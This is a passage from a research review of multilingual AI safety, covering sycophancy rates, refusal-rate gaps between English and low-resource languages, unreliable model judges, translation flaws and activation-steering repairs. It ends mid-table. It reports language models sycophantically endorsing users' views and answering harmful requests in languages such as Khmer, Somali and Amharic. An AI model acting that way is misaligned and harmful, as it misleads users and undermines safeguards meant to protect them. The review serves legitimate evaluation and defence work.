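If a model writes poor Khmer, it is hard to tell whether a bad answer comes from weak safeguards or weak grammar. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* by not asking models to write anything. They studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts, in six open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters.

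For each prompt, they prepared one answer that endorsed the user's view and one that disagreed or declined. They then measured how probable the model considered each answer, word piece by word piece. For an answer of N pieces, the score is

score = (1 ÷ N) × sum of log P(each piece | the prompt and the pieces before it)

Dividing by N keeps a short answer from winning just because it is short. The sycophancy rate is the share of prompts for which the agreeing answer scores higher. Shah and colleagues used 4,950 prompts on 33 topics in each of 38 languages, and two people per language checked the translations. The rates, in percent, were:

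| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | "Zero-shot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1 | 31.5 | 35.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3 | 42.5 | 45.2 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3 | 46.6 | 55.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0 | 52.8 | 57.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0 | 26.9 | 39.2 |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5 | 19.5 | 56.8 |

The low-resource group includes Hindi, Tamil and Urdu. The "zero-shot" group has five languages, among them Khmer, Lao and Burmese, that are nearly absent from the data used to teach models to follow instructions. Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M were almost equally sycophantic in the high- and low-resource groups, which Shah and colleagues attribute to training aimed at the low-resource languages. Both models were much more sycophantic in the zero-shot languages.

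Dangerous topics received no consistent extra protection. Sycophancy was higher in zero-shot languages than in high-resource ones by 12.5 to 40.9 points on subjects such as illegal activities and drugs, and by 10.2 to 34.6 points on neutral subjects such as technology.

This method avoids the problem of broken grammar, but not poor comprehension. A model that understood neither answer might pick the agreeing one about half the time. In the zero-shot languages, four of the six models had rates within about 7 points of 50%, so part of the rise could be guesswork rather than a greater willingness to agree. Several models exceeded 70% on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao, which guessing alone wouldn't produce. Even there, the agreeing answers may have used more common words. Scoring the same answers without the prompts would help to rule this out.

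The results also show which of two prepared texts a model prefers, and these texts may differ from what the model would write. They are good evidence that small models' preferences become less safe in languages they handle poorly, but they do not show how often users would receive harmful answers.

### Looking for the refusal signal inside the model

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked for signs of refusal inside small open models, using prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. A language model represents each prompt as a long list of numbers. Oppong and colleagues averaged these lists for harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The result, r(English), is the direction in which harmful prompts differ from harmless ones. They did the same for each African language and calculated how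 much of the English signal remained:

retained signal = (r(Twi) · r(English)) ÷ (r(English) · r(English)) × 100%

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The retained signal is 100% if the two differences are identical and 0% if they are unrelated. It was between −8% and 9% in 11 of the 12 model-language combinations. The exception was Swahili in Llama 3.1 8B, at about 27%. Native speakers who read the models' replies also found Llama's refusals comparatively good in Swahili.

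However, the harmless prompts came from different collections for different languages, so some of the low figures may reflect differences in subject and style as well as in how the models represent harm. Oppong and colleagues also point out that their evidence is correlational, and that models break Amharic into so many fragments that the measurement may be distorted.

To connect the internal signal with behaviour, Oppong and colleagues calculated the probability that a model would produce one of several standard refusal phrases. It averaged about 1%, and they conclude that the models fail to begin a refusal in more than 98.8% of cases. This conclusion is too strong, because a chatbot can refuse in words that are not on the list or, as they acknowledge, in an unexpected language. The probabilities also can't show how large the gap with English is, because there is no matching figure for English.

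The replies support the distinction between harmful and irrelevant answers. Native speakers reported endless repetition, French replies to Twi prompts, corrupted Amharic script and, from a model without safety training, invented Bible verses. They also reported some harmful answers, so poor language skills do not explain every failure.

### Small open models and current commercial ones

Small open models show the largest and most consistent drops in refusal rates. Their rates fell by 40 to 93 points in Somali, and Aziz and colleagues, who tested three small open models in 23 languages, also found safety failures in the low-resource ones. Among the newer commercial models in the *TukaBench* table, the drop ranged from less than 1 point for Grok 4.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 to 38 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. These studies used different languages and requests, so the ranges are not directly comparable,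 but the difference between the best commercial models and the small open ones is too large to dismiss.

Commercial models are not necessarily safe in these languages. On the translated benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company, both gave unsafe answers to 2% of requests in English. In the African languages, the average was 4% for Opus and 32% for Haiku. Qwen 3.5 27B, an open model, came close to Opus in the combined results for the African languages, with unsafe answers to 7.9% of requests, compared with 7.5% for Opus. Small models deserve particular attention because, as *SomaliBench Eval* notes, developers increasingly build them into low-cost products for African and diaspora users.

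Newer models have usually refused harmful requests more often than their predecessors. The refusal rate in the six African languages was 18% for GPT-3.5, 61% for GPT-4o and 83% for GPT-5.2. It rose from 46% for Grok 3 to 78% for Grok 4.3. Because all of these models were given the same requests, this is better evidence of progress than a comparison between studies from different years.

No independent test in low-resource languages appears to cover OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 or the models released after them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 responds safely to most harmful requests and has one of the lowest rates of unnecessary refusal among recent models. Such improvements could plausibly extend to Hausa or Amharic, given the progress from GPT-4o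 to GPT-5.2, but the results for Claude Haiku 4.5 are a reason to test this directly.

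## How much of a measured gap is real?

A gap between languages is real if it comes from the system and not from the test. Chatbots do behave differently across languages, but errors in a test can move the measured difference by several percentage points in either direction. Besides sampling error, four problems can distort a comparison between English and another language:

| Problem | How it can exaggerate a gap | How it can hide a gap |
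|---|---|---|
| Bad translation | A harmful request turns into a harmless one, but an answer still counts as unsafe | A harmful request loses its meaning, so the reply is harmless |
| Weak model judge | The judge marks safe replies in the other language as unsafe | The judge misses unsafe replies in the other language |
| Incomprehension | An irrelevant reply counts as a failure to refuse | An irrelevant reply counts as safe |
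| Cultural differences | A reply that is acceptable locally counts as unsafe | The test leaves out harms specific to the place |

### Separating the causes

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, by Zhang, Patel and colleagues at Stanford University, is the most detailed attempt to separate these causes. They used MultiJail, a set of 315 English requests translated into Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, Thai, Korean, Vietnamese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese. They sent each request ten times in each language to 61 configurations of 16 commercial models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, and collected about 1.9 million replies. Each configuration is a model with a particular setting for how random its replies are.

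GPT-5.2 graded each reply from 1 (a full answer to a harmful request) to 5 (a safe refusal). Scores of 4 or 5 counted as safe. The team left out irrelevant, incoherent and missing replies, which made up 0.7% of the total.

Zhang and colleagues analysed the grades with item response theory, a method from educational testing. Exam boards use it to estimate how able each pupil is and how hard each question is from the same set of answers. Here the configurations are the pupils, the harmful requests are the questions, and a safe reply is a correct answer:

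P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) equal to 50%. The other terms are:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | How safe the configuration is in general |
| δ | How much safer (or, if negative, less safe) the configuration is in this language than in English |
| β | How hard the request is to handle safely in English |
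| γ | How much harder the language makes all requests |
| τ | How much harder this request is in this language than the other terms predict |
| α | How sharply the request separates safer configurations from less safe ones |

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. Suppose that α = 1, θ = 1 and β = −2, and that another language also has δ = 0 but has γ = 0.3 and τ = 0.6. The probability of a safe reply is σ(1 + 2) = σ(3) = 0.953 in English and σ(3 − 0.9) = σ(2.1) = 0.891 in the other language, so the unsafe-response rate rises from 4.7% to 10.9%. A third of the added difficulty comes from the language in general (γ) and two thirds from this particular request in that language (τ). We could not work out this split by comparing the two rates alone.

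The same added difficulty lowers the probability of a safe reply more for a less safe chatbot. If θ were −1, that probability would fall from 0.731 to 0.525, a drop of 21 points instead of 6. Two chatbots can therefore have very different gaps in percentage points even if a language makes requests harder for both by the same amount.

γ and τ are difficult to tell apart because both make a request harder in a given language. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked the 40 requests that behaved most consistently across languages and assumed that τ was close to zero for these. They call this selection a heuristic and acknowledge that it is imperfect. In simulations based on their estimates, between 2.5% and 27% of the 40 chosen requests had a language-specific difficulty, depending on how common such difficulties were overall.

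The model's predictions are a further check on whether its terms describe something real. When the team withheld all results for one language, the model could still predict which replies in that language would be safe, scoring 0.875 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the team withheld a whole family of models, it scored 0.834, lower than the 0.863 from a simple table of how often the other families had handled each request safely in each language.

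Replies were also less consistent in low-resource languages. In Javanese, Bengali and Swahili, the same configuration was more likely than in English to refuse a request on one try and answer it on another. A test that sends each request only once is therefore less reliable in those languages.

### Faulty translations and foreign concepts

A high τ shows that a request is unusually hard in one language, but not why. The cause could be a bad translation, a cultural mismatch or a real weakness in the safeguards, so Zhang and colleagues looked for each separately.

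Translation quality had little effect overall. The correlation between automatic quality scores and τ was about −0.10, so the scores explained about 1% of the variance in τ.

A few bad translations still affected the results. Native speakers checked all 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali. They rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66, so 11% were faulty, even though native speakers were supposed to have produced MultiJail's translations. The average τ was 0.58 for the 40 worst translations and 0.13 for the good ones. One request about stealing a car had become a question in Bengali about warming one up. Only 43% of the replies to it counted as safe, so the mistranslation probably made Bengali look less safe than it was.

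The 1% figure may not apply to other datasets or to the languages with the least text. Most of the translations in MultiJail were good, so their quality varied little, which makes a correlation harder to detect. The automatic scores also agreed only loosely with the native speakers' ratings. No native speakers checked the Swahili or Javanese translations. These two languages had the highest shares of requests that were harder than in English even after allowing for the general effect of the language (34% and 44%, compared with 17% to 27% in the others).

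Translations can be much worse than MultiJail's. Mustafa and Wu describe a benchmark called LinguaSafe, whose translations initially had error rates of 71% in Bengali and 36% in Malay. A language model's rewrites and human corrections reduced the rates to 12% and 3%.

Even a perfect translation can change how a request comes across. Native speakers in the Stanford study examined 30 perfectly translated requests with an extreme τ and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some of these referred to American institutions such as the FBI, and others seemed less threatening or less specific in the new language. Because the sample is small and limited to extreme cases, Zhang and colleagues treat cultural mismatch as a plausible cause of some outliers, not a general explanation.

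Some of the original requests were also questionable tests of safety. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 as mostly harmless or open to a harmless reading. One was a request for advice on how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details, which is safe for a chatbot to answer in any language.

### Why were some models least safe in English?

Twenty-two of the 61 configurations gave unsafe answers most often in English. They were all 16 Grok configurations, all 4 from DeepSeek and 2 of the 5 from Claude, with none from GPT or Gemini. When the team repeated the analysis with one configuration per model, 6 of 16 models showed the same pattern.

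Grok's average unsafe-response rate was much higher in English (22.0%) than in Bengali (12.3%). Most of the difference came from versions that answer without reasoning first, which had rates of 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. Versions that reason first had rates of 10.0% and 6.8%. Zhang and colleagues read 300 pairs of requests and replies from the reversed configurations and confirmed that the English replies complied in detail where those in low-resource languages briefly refused.

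Weaker understanding of the other languages could have left Grok with less to offer, but this seems to explain little of the gap. Only 0.7% of its replies in Bengali, 1.8% in Swahili and 4.0% in Javanese showed a failure to understand the language, and excluding them changed the unsafe-response rates by less than 1 percentage point. The check covered only Grok, and a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, classified the replies. It counted any reply that engaged with the request as evidence of understanding, so it could have missed subtler misunderstandings.

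Another possibility is that requests written in English work best in English. Zhang and colleagues consider this unlikely, since every model family received the same requests and only some showed the reversal. They also found the reversal with XSafety, a different benchmark translated by Google Translate, where 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English. This group included eight GPT configurations that had not shown the reversal before, and eight from Grok no longer showed it. The reversal is therefore not confined to one dataset, but which models show it seems to depend partly on the requests.

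The developers may also have aimed for different balances between helpfulness and safety. If a developer trained a model to answer freely using mostly English examples, the model might be less permissive in Bengali than in English. This would fit the differences between model families, but the study did not test it or propose a mechanism.

The study included only commercial models, not the small open ones that have shown the largest drops in refusals. Its results are good evidence that a low-resource language is not always the least safe one, but they do not show that the usual gap is not real.

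### The joint test by government institutes

A second large study, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), compared human and model-judge verdicts on the same replies. AI safety institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK ran the test jointly. The paper came out in January 2026, but the testing ran up to February 2025, so the models are old.

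The institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. They prepared more than 6,000 newly translated requests on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (attempts to make a chatbot ignore its rules). A third model judged whether each reply was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. People then made the same two judgments.

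Human graders judged an average of 85.1% of replies acceptable for one model and 73.7% for the other, though the report does not identify which model got which score. Safety was usually slightly lower in the other languages than in English. On privacy, however, English scored 8 points below the best of the other languages for one model and 14 points below for the other.

When an English reply and its counterpart in another language received different grades, the replies differed in more than 80% of cases. In the rest, graders interpreted similar replies differently. This is the most direct evidence that most of the measured differences are real, although it depends on few graders, with only one each for Farsi and Telugu.

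The judge and the human graders disagreed at these rates:

| Language | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Cantonese, English, Malay, Swahili | 5% or less |

Disagreement between the judge and the graders did not follow the amount of text available in each language, since it was highest in Japanese and low in Swahili. But the tests differed across languages, and the Cantonese version had no jailbreaking requests, which caused the most disagreement in the non-English languages that included them. The rates also seem to combine disagreements about whether a reply was acceptable with disagreements about whether it was a refusal. In French, the judge and the graders agreed on acceptability 97% of the time, and most of their disagreements were about refusal.

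The Japanese team published the most useful breakdown, covering 400 replies from each model to requests about crime, privacy and intellectual property:

| Unacceptable replies | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| According to people | 81 | 30 |
| According to the judge | 41 | 11 |

The judge accepted 59 of the 111 replies that human graders found unacceptable, and it never rejected a reply that they accepted. Without the graders, the measured rate of unacceptable replies would have been 10% instead of 20% for Model 1, and 3% instead of 8% for Model 2. If a judge is this lenient in Japanese but more accurate in English, the test will understate any gap between the two languages. The true disagreement between the judge and the graders may have been larger, because the graders could see the judge's verdicts.

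### Why people and the judge disagreed

Most often, the chatbot opened with a warning but then gave harmful information. The judge tended to treat the warning as sufficient. In one Telugu reply, the judge accepted step-by-step instructions because the reply ended with a short section on ethics.

The judge also had trouble recognising refusals. Farsi replies often began with an explanation and declined only later, possibly because a blunt refusal can seem impolite, and the judge missed refusals that did not come at the start. It also missed a Swahili refusal that began with the words for "Sorry, I can't". A test that relied on such a judge would undercount refusals in these languages.

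Names and laws also affected the grading. The judge accepted an English story about a gunslinger with a Western name but rejected the Farsi version, where the name was Afghan. One request tested whether a chatbot would reproduce T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, but the Cantonese grader applied Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired, so supplying the poem would not infringe it.

Human grades are also imperfect. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds when they saw the same reply again. They recommended grading replies on several levels instead of as acceptable or unacceptable. Some of the disagreement between people and the judge therefore comes from borderline cases rather than the judge's mistakes.

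Incomprehension was a bigger problem here than in the Stanford study. One model answered more than 75% of the Telugu requests in English, and both models gave irrelevant replies. The Telugu grader marked many of these as harmless, which makes a model look safer without showing that its safeguards work. Irrelevant replies also took the place of many refusals in the Somali and African results described earlier. The Stanford finding that incomprehension changed rates by less than 1 point should therefore not be applied to models that know a language poorly.

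### How reliable are model judges?

The share of replies on which two graders agree can be misleading when most replies are safe. If each of them independently marks 95% of replies as safe, they will agree on 90.5% by chance. Researchers therefore often report kappa, which corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the two graders agree on 95% of replies, kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

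In the Stanford study, two authors graded 300 replies and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% and 97% of them, with kappas of 0.80 and 0.83. The agreement is high, but there were only 30 replies per language. Native speakers assessed the replies in Chinese, Thai and Bengali. The evaluators used Google Translate for the other languages, so the apparently perfect agreement in Swahili depends partly on how well Google Translate handles Swahili.

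Zhang and colleagues also compared GPT-5.2 with two other judges on 9,450 replies. Agreement among the three (kappa) was highest in Korean, at 0.80, and was 0.78 in English, 0.72 in Swahili, 0.68 in Bengali and 0.66 in Javanese. The choice of judge changed the results more than the correction for incomprehension did. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge raised the unsafe-response rate from 28.8% to 32.7% for one Grok configuration and from 6.6% to 9.7% for one GPT-4o mini configuration.

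In *IndicSafe*, 18 bilingual annotators checked GPT-4o's verdicts on 3,000 replies, and the average kappa across languages was 0.63. Many of the disagreements were over borderline replies. This check was much larger than the Stanford one, and its lower agreement may be closer to what researchers should expect in South Asian languages.

A cleaner way to test a judge is to show it the same reply in several languages. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 356 requests, then translated the requests and replies into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi with Google Translate. Six judges assessed every version. If a judge's verdict changes between languages, either the judge is inconsistent or the translation has altered the reply.

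For requests about violence and other obvious harms, each judge's safety verdicts matched across languages 85% to 97% of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.80. The judges were less reliable on requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance and on automated decisions about people, with corrected agreement of 0.09 to 0.58. GPT-4o mini, which was grading its own replies, gave every reply in this second group the same verdict, so its verdicts were perfectly consistent but couldn't distinguish safe replies from unsafe ones.

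Inconsistent verdicts can distort a gap, but they can also cancel out. Suppose 20 of 100 replies are unsafe, and a judge misses 10 of them but wrongly flags 8 of the 80 safe ones. The judge would report an unsafe-response rate of 18%, close to the true 20%, despite being wrong about 18 replies. Researchers need to compare verdicts reply by reply, not just overall rates.

Many researchers don't check model judges in the languages where checking matters most. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) examined 33 papers that used model judges in multilingual research. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the judge with people or with known correct answers in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. Eight made no such check, and three of those used the judge on low-resource languages. One of the three was Okewunmi and colleagues' study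 of typos in Yoruba, so the sharp fall in performance it reported may partly reflect the judges' own weakness in Yoruba.

The same survey cites a study of 25 languages in which the average kappa was only about 0.3 and consistency was particularly poor in low-resource languages. Larger judges and those trained on more languages were not reliably better. The study covered tasks such as translation and summarisation, where quality is harder to grade than a clear refusal, which may explain why safety judges do better.

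### Translated, adapted and natively written tests

Better judges can't fix a test that has the wrong questions. Of the 37 benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu reviewed, 2 were translated entirely from English, 8 were written entirely in the languages being tested, 2 were generated by models, and 25 combined these methods. Ten of the 37 measure general ability instead of safety.

The main advantage of a translated test is that each request can be compared directly with its English counterpart. However, a translated test also carries over the assumptions of the people who wrote the original. An adapted test replaces details such as names, institutions and laws, but these changes can be superficial. Mustafa and Wu criticise one dataset for replacing American Social Security numbers with India's Aadhaar identity numbers while keeping the same Western categories of harm.

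Natively written tests can cover harms that a translated test would miss. IndoSafety, an Indonesian benchmark in the review, has seven local categories, including regional separatism and supernatural beliefs. It also tests colloquial Indonesian and local languages such as Javanese and Sundanese, in which models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe replies much more often. A test in formal Indonesian alone would have understated the gap for many users.

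The drawback of natively written requests is that they may be harder or easier than those in an English test. On FLAMES, a Chinese benchmark that draws on Chinese values, 53% of the requests led ChatGPT to give an unsafe reply, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% on two other Chinese benchmarks. FLAMES also used more adversarial requests, so cultural content can't explain the whole difference.

The type of test can also change the size of the gap measured for the same chatbots. In *TukaBench*, as described earlier, the gap was wide on translated requests, narrower on adapted ones and absent on newly written ones. Even the new requests were written in English first, though, so they were not native to the African languages.

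*AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) is a recent example of a fully native test. It contains 2,951 requests written directly in Albanian, a language with about 7.5 million speakers, on 11 subjects including self-harm, health, family and radicalisation. The requests average fewer than nine words or word pieces, to resemble what people might type into a chatbot. Some are written as if by a young or vulnerable user and others as if by someone with bad intentions. A project manager checked that each request fitted its category, and the team removed duplicates and ambiguous items.

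The dataset uses only standard Albanian. Zaghouani and colleagues warn that it may underestimate the risk because people often express harmful ideas in slang or in the country's dialects, Gheg and Tosk. Native authorship does not guarantee a representative sample in other languages either. According to Mustafa and Wu, 110 native speakers from eight countries contributed to the Arabic benchmark AraSafe, but about two thirds came from Egypt.

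Native tests are also expensive to build. A hate speech benchmark in 15 African languages required work from more than 20 institutions, and another project paid professionals between $19 and $54 an hour to adapt its requests into 28 languages.

Zaghouani and colleagues did not test any chatbots, so the Albanian dataset can't yet show whether a gap exists. It includes English translations, but these come from Google Translate and were not systematically corrected. A comparison using them would have translation errors in the English text, rather than in the low-resource language as is usual. A stronger design would start with one set of requests written in Albanian and another written in English, and have fluent speakers translate each set into the other language. If a chatbot did worse in Albanian on both sets, bad translation would be an unlikely explanation.

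## Why do safeguards learned in English fail to carry over?

When a chatbot fails to refuse a harmful request in Yoruba that it would refuse in English, there are two main explanations. It may not recognise the request as harmful, or it may recognise the harm but not act on it. Both failures can produce the same reply, but they need different repairs. A model that can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones in Yoruba has to learn more Yoruba, while a model that can may need only a small adjustment. (Any full explanation must also fit the commercial models that were least safe in English.)

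Here, "recognise" means only that the numbers inside the model differ systematically between harmful and harmless requests. Researchers can check this in open models, whose internal calculations anyone can inspect, but outsiders can't check it in commercial models.

### What is a direction inside a model?

A model represents a request as lists of numbers called activations, which it recalculates at each layer. These work like coordinates, so if harmful requests tend to lie on one side of harmless ones, the line from the average harmless request to the average harmful one gives a "harmfulness direction".

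Aziz and colleagues took the activations at the last token of each request and calculated

direction v = (harmful average − harmless average) ÷ length of that difference

harmfulness score of a request = its activations · v

The score, which uses the same dot operation as the retained signal, measures how far a request lies along the direction.

Suppose a model has only two activations, which average (1, 1) on harmless requests and (4, 5) on harmful ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so v is (0.6, 0.8). The average harmless request scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, and the average harmful one scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4. If the model refuses every request that scores above the midpoint of 3.9, it will catch most harmful requests.

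Now suppose that in another language the averages are 0.4 for harmless requests and 3.4 for harmful ones. The two groups are still 3 points apart, so the harm may be easy to detect. But the average for harmful requests is below 3.9, so the model will fail to refuse most of them.

### Harm that models detect but do not refuse

Aziz and colleagues found a similar pattern in three small open models. They used 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each of 23 languages, translated from English with Google Translate. The models refused these percentages of the harmful requests:

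| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 |
| Average | 87.9 | 78.9 | 43.9 |

The models refused only about 10% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages. The judge, GPT-4o mini, was instructed to count garbled and irrelevant replies as non-refusals, so harmful answers may account for only part of the fall in refusals. In a check of 600 replies, the judge agreed with human graders 92.5% of the time. Most of its errors were non-refusals counted as refusals, so the true refusal rates in these languages may be slightly lower.

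Aziz and colleagues tested whether the models recognised the harm by calculating a single direction from the ten high-resource languages combined and using it to score requests in the other languages. They measured the separation with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC was above 0.85 for most languages and well above 0.5 even for the weakest low-resource results. In several cases, a model separated harmful from harmless requests well but rarely refused the harmful ones.

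However, in all three models, harmful requests scored lower on average in low-resource languages. AUC doesn't reflect this drop because it depends only on how requests rank against each other, not on their actual scores.

This pattern alone doesn't show that the lower scores cause the missing refusals. Aziz and colleagues tested this by adding the harmfulness direction to the model's activations in increasing amounts. Refusals in low-resource languages rose, and they peaked at a larger addition than in high-resource languages. This is good evidence that a weak signal is part of the problem. But adding enough of the direction can also make a model refuse harmless requests, so a useful fix has to increase refusals only for harmful ones.

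### The calibrated repair

The repair starts with a simple classifier that uses the model's activations to label requests as harmful or harmless. It uses ten directions drawn from the high-resource languages instead of one, because harm doesn't look exactly the same in each language. Aziz and colleagues calibrated it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language, mainly to find the right threshold for that language's scores. When the classifier labels a request as harmful, the method adds the harmfulness direction, which raises the score towards the range typical of harmful requests in high-resource languages. A separate step is meant to keep the model answering harmless requests. The method doesn't change the model's parameters.

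The average refusal selectivity across the six low-resource languages, in percentage points, was:

| Model | Unmodified | Repair without target-language examples | Repair with 32 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |
| Average | 34.0 | 44.4 | 54.5 |

The full repair raised the models' refusal rate from 43.9% to 67.2% for harmful requests, and only from 9.9% to 12.7% for harmless ones. Llama became less selective without examples in the target language, so a threshold learned from high-resource languages doesn't always carry over.

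Two earlier methods that also adjust activations did much worse with the same data. CAST reached a selectivity of 33.6, about the same as the unmodified models. AdaSteer reached only 6.8 because it refused more than half of the harmless requests. Aziz and colleagues adapted both methods to their own data, so these may not be the best results either can achieve.

They also report that the repair did not reduce the models' general ability, which they measured with a multiple-choice knowledge test in four of the six languages. This is weak evidence because the models had little accuracy to lose. They scored between 23% and 35% before the repair, and guessing among four options would score 25%.

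The repair also worked on IndoSafety, the Indonesian benchmark described earlier, whose requests native speakers wrote or edited. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 6% to 68% for Qwen, from 15% to 89% for Gemma and from 16% to 60% for Llama. The benefit is therefore not limited to machine-translated requests. This test has no matching refusal rates for harmless requests, so it can't show how well the repaired models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

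The remaining failures differed between models. In Gemma, 94% occurred because the classifier mistook a harmful request for a harmless one. In Qwen, 68% occurred even though the classifier was right and the method had added the direction. Llama's failures were split about evenly between the two types. For Qwen in Amharic, the classifier identified 84% of harmful requests, but the model still failed to refuse more than half of all harmful requests. Qwen may be unable to write a coherent refusal in Amharic, and a garbled reply counts as a failure. If so, neither a more accurate classifier nor a stronger added direction would be enough.

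### The case for weak recognition

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, which introduced the set of requests that Aziz and colleagues extended, offers the main opposing explanation. It found that the refusal directions for different languages are roughly parallel, so the models seem to represent refusal similarly across languages. But harmful and harmless requests were often poorly separated outside English. According to this account, the refusal mechanism works but receives too weak a signal because the model doesn't clearly recognise the harm.

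The only clearly low-resource language in that study was Yoruba. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir and tested a larger Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Ivanova measured separation with silhouette scores, which compare a request's average distance from its own group (a) with its average distance from the other group (b):

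silhouette score = (b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b

A score near 1 means that the groups are compact and far apart, and a score near 0 means that they overlap. The last column shows the effect of adding the English refusal direction:

| Language | Silhouette score | Harmful requests not refused | Not refused after adding the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.356 | 4.9% | – |
| Belarusian | 0.169 | 24.7% | 1% |
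| Yoruba | 0.085 | 61.5% | – |
| Tajik | 0.065 | 92.0% | 43% |
| Bashkir | 0.046 | 87.9% | 41% |

Refusals were rarest in the languages with the poorest separation. Adding the English direction almost eliminated the failures in Belarusian but left more than 40% in Tajik and Bashkir. This suggests that a weak signal is not the whole problem in those two languages, although a larger addition might have prevented more failures.

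The scores for Tajik and Bashkir may also be too low, because measuring at a single layer can miss information that is present in others. Ivanova measured all the languages at layer 30, where the English signal was most useful. The Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction at around layers 20 to 25. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) found that, in three models and eight languages, safety signals were almost absent from early layers and concentrated in late ones, but the order in which signs of harm and harmlessness appeared depended on the model.

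Low silhouette scores are also compatible with the high AUCs that Aziz and colleagues reported. Silhouette scores fall when each group is widely spread, even if the spread has nothing to do with harm. AUC depends only on how requests rank along one line. Two groups can therefore have a low silhouette score even when most harmful requests rank higher along that line than most harmless ones.

*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) found evidence for both explanations in the same experiment, which paired each of 385 harmful requests with a harmless one of similar structure and length. This control is important because Aziz and colleagues took their harmful requests from safety benchmarks and their harmless ones from a collection of general instructions, so their harmfulness direction might partly reflect differences in subject or style.

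Ifebi and colleagues used the matched pairs to train classifiers to detect harm from the activations of three small open models in 18 languages. In Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, the AUC was at least 0.85 even where the models often failed to refuse. The harm signal was present but too weak to trigger a refusal. In Yoruba and Zulu, detection fell almost to chance in the late layers. A failure to act may thus be more common in languages that a model handles moderately well, and a failure to recognise harm more common in those it handles very poorly. However, Ifebi and colleagues classified most failures as mixed, with both the harm signal and the refusal signal weakened.

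The studies still disagree about some languages. Aziz and colleagues could detect harm in Yoruba, perhaps because they measured middle layers or because their unmatched requests were easier to separate. Their results are harder to reconcile with those of Oppong and colleagues, who found a retained signal near zero for Amharic, meaning that harmful and harmless requests have almost the same average score on the English direction. The comparison by Aziz and colleagues is probably more reliable because they used translations of the same harmless requests in every language.

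Oppong and colleagues also give an example of a failure to act. Mistral answered a harmful request in fluent, grammatical Swahili, so its Swahili was good enough to understand the request and respond to it. One reply can't show how common this failure is.

The evidence suggests that failure to act on recognised harm is a major cause in small open models, and that weak recognition adds to the problem in the languages they know least. Aziz and colleagues accept that models may need new learning in some languages where they separate harmful from harmless requests only weakly. Their results for Llama support this, since its classifiers were the least accurate of the three models' and remained poor in Burmese even after calibration with examples from most of the other low-resource languages.

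### Which causes in training have researchers tested?

These measurements describe what goes wrong inside a trained model, but not how training caused it. Researchers have proposed four main causes and tested each by changing the training, though not all of the tests measured safety across languages.

| Proposed cause | What researchers changed | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Too little text in the main training run | Added multilingual text to an existing model | Harmful answers in high- and low-resource languages |
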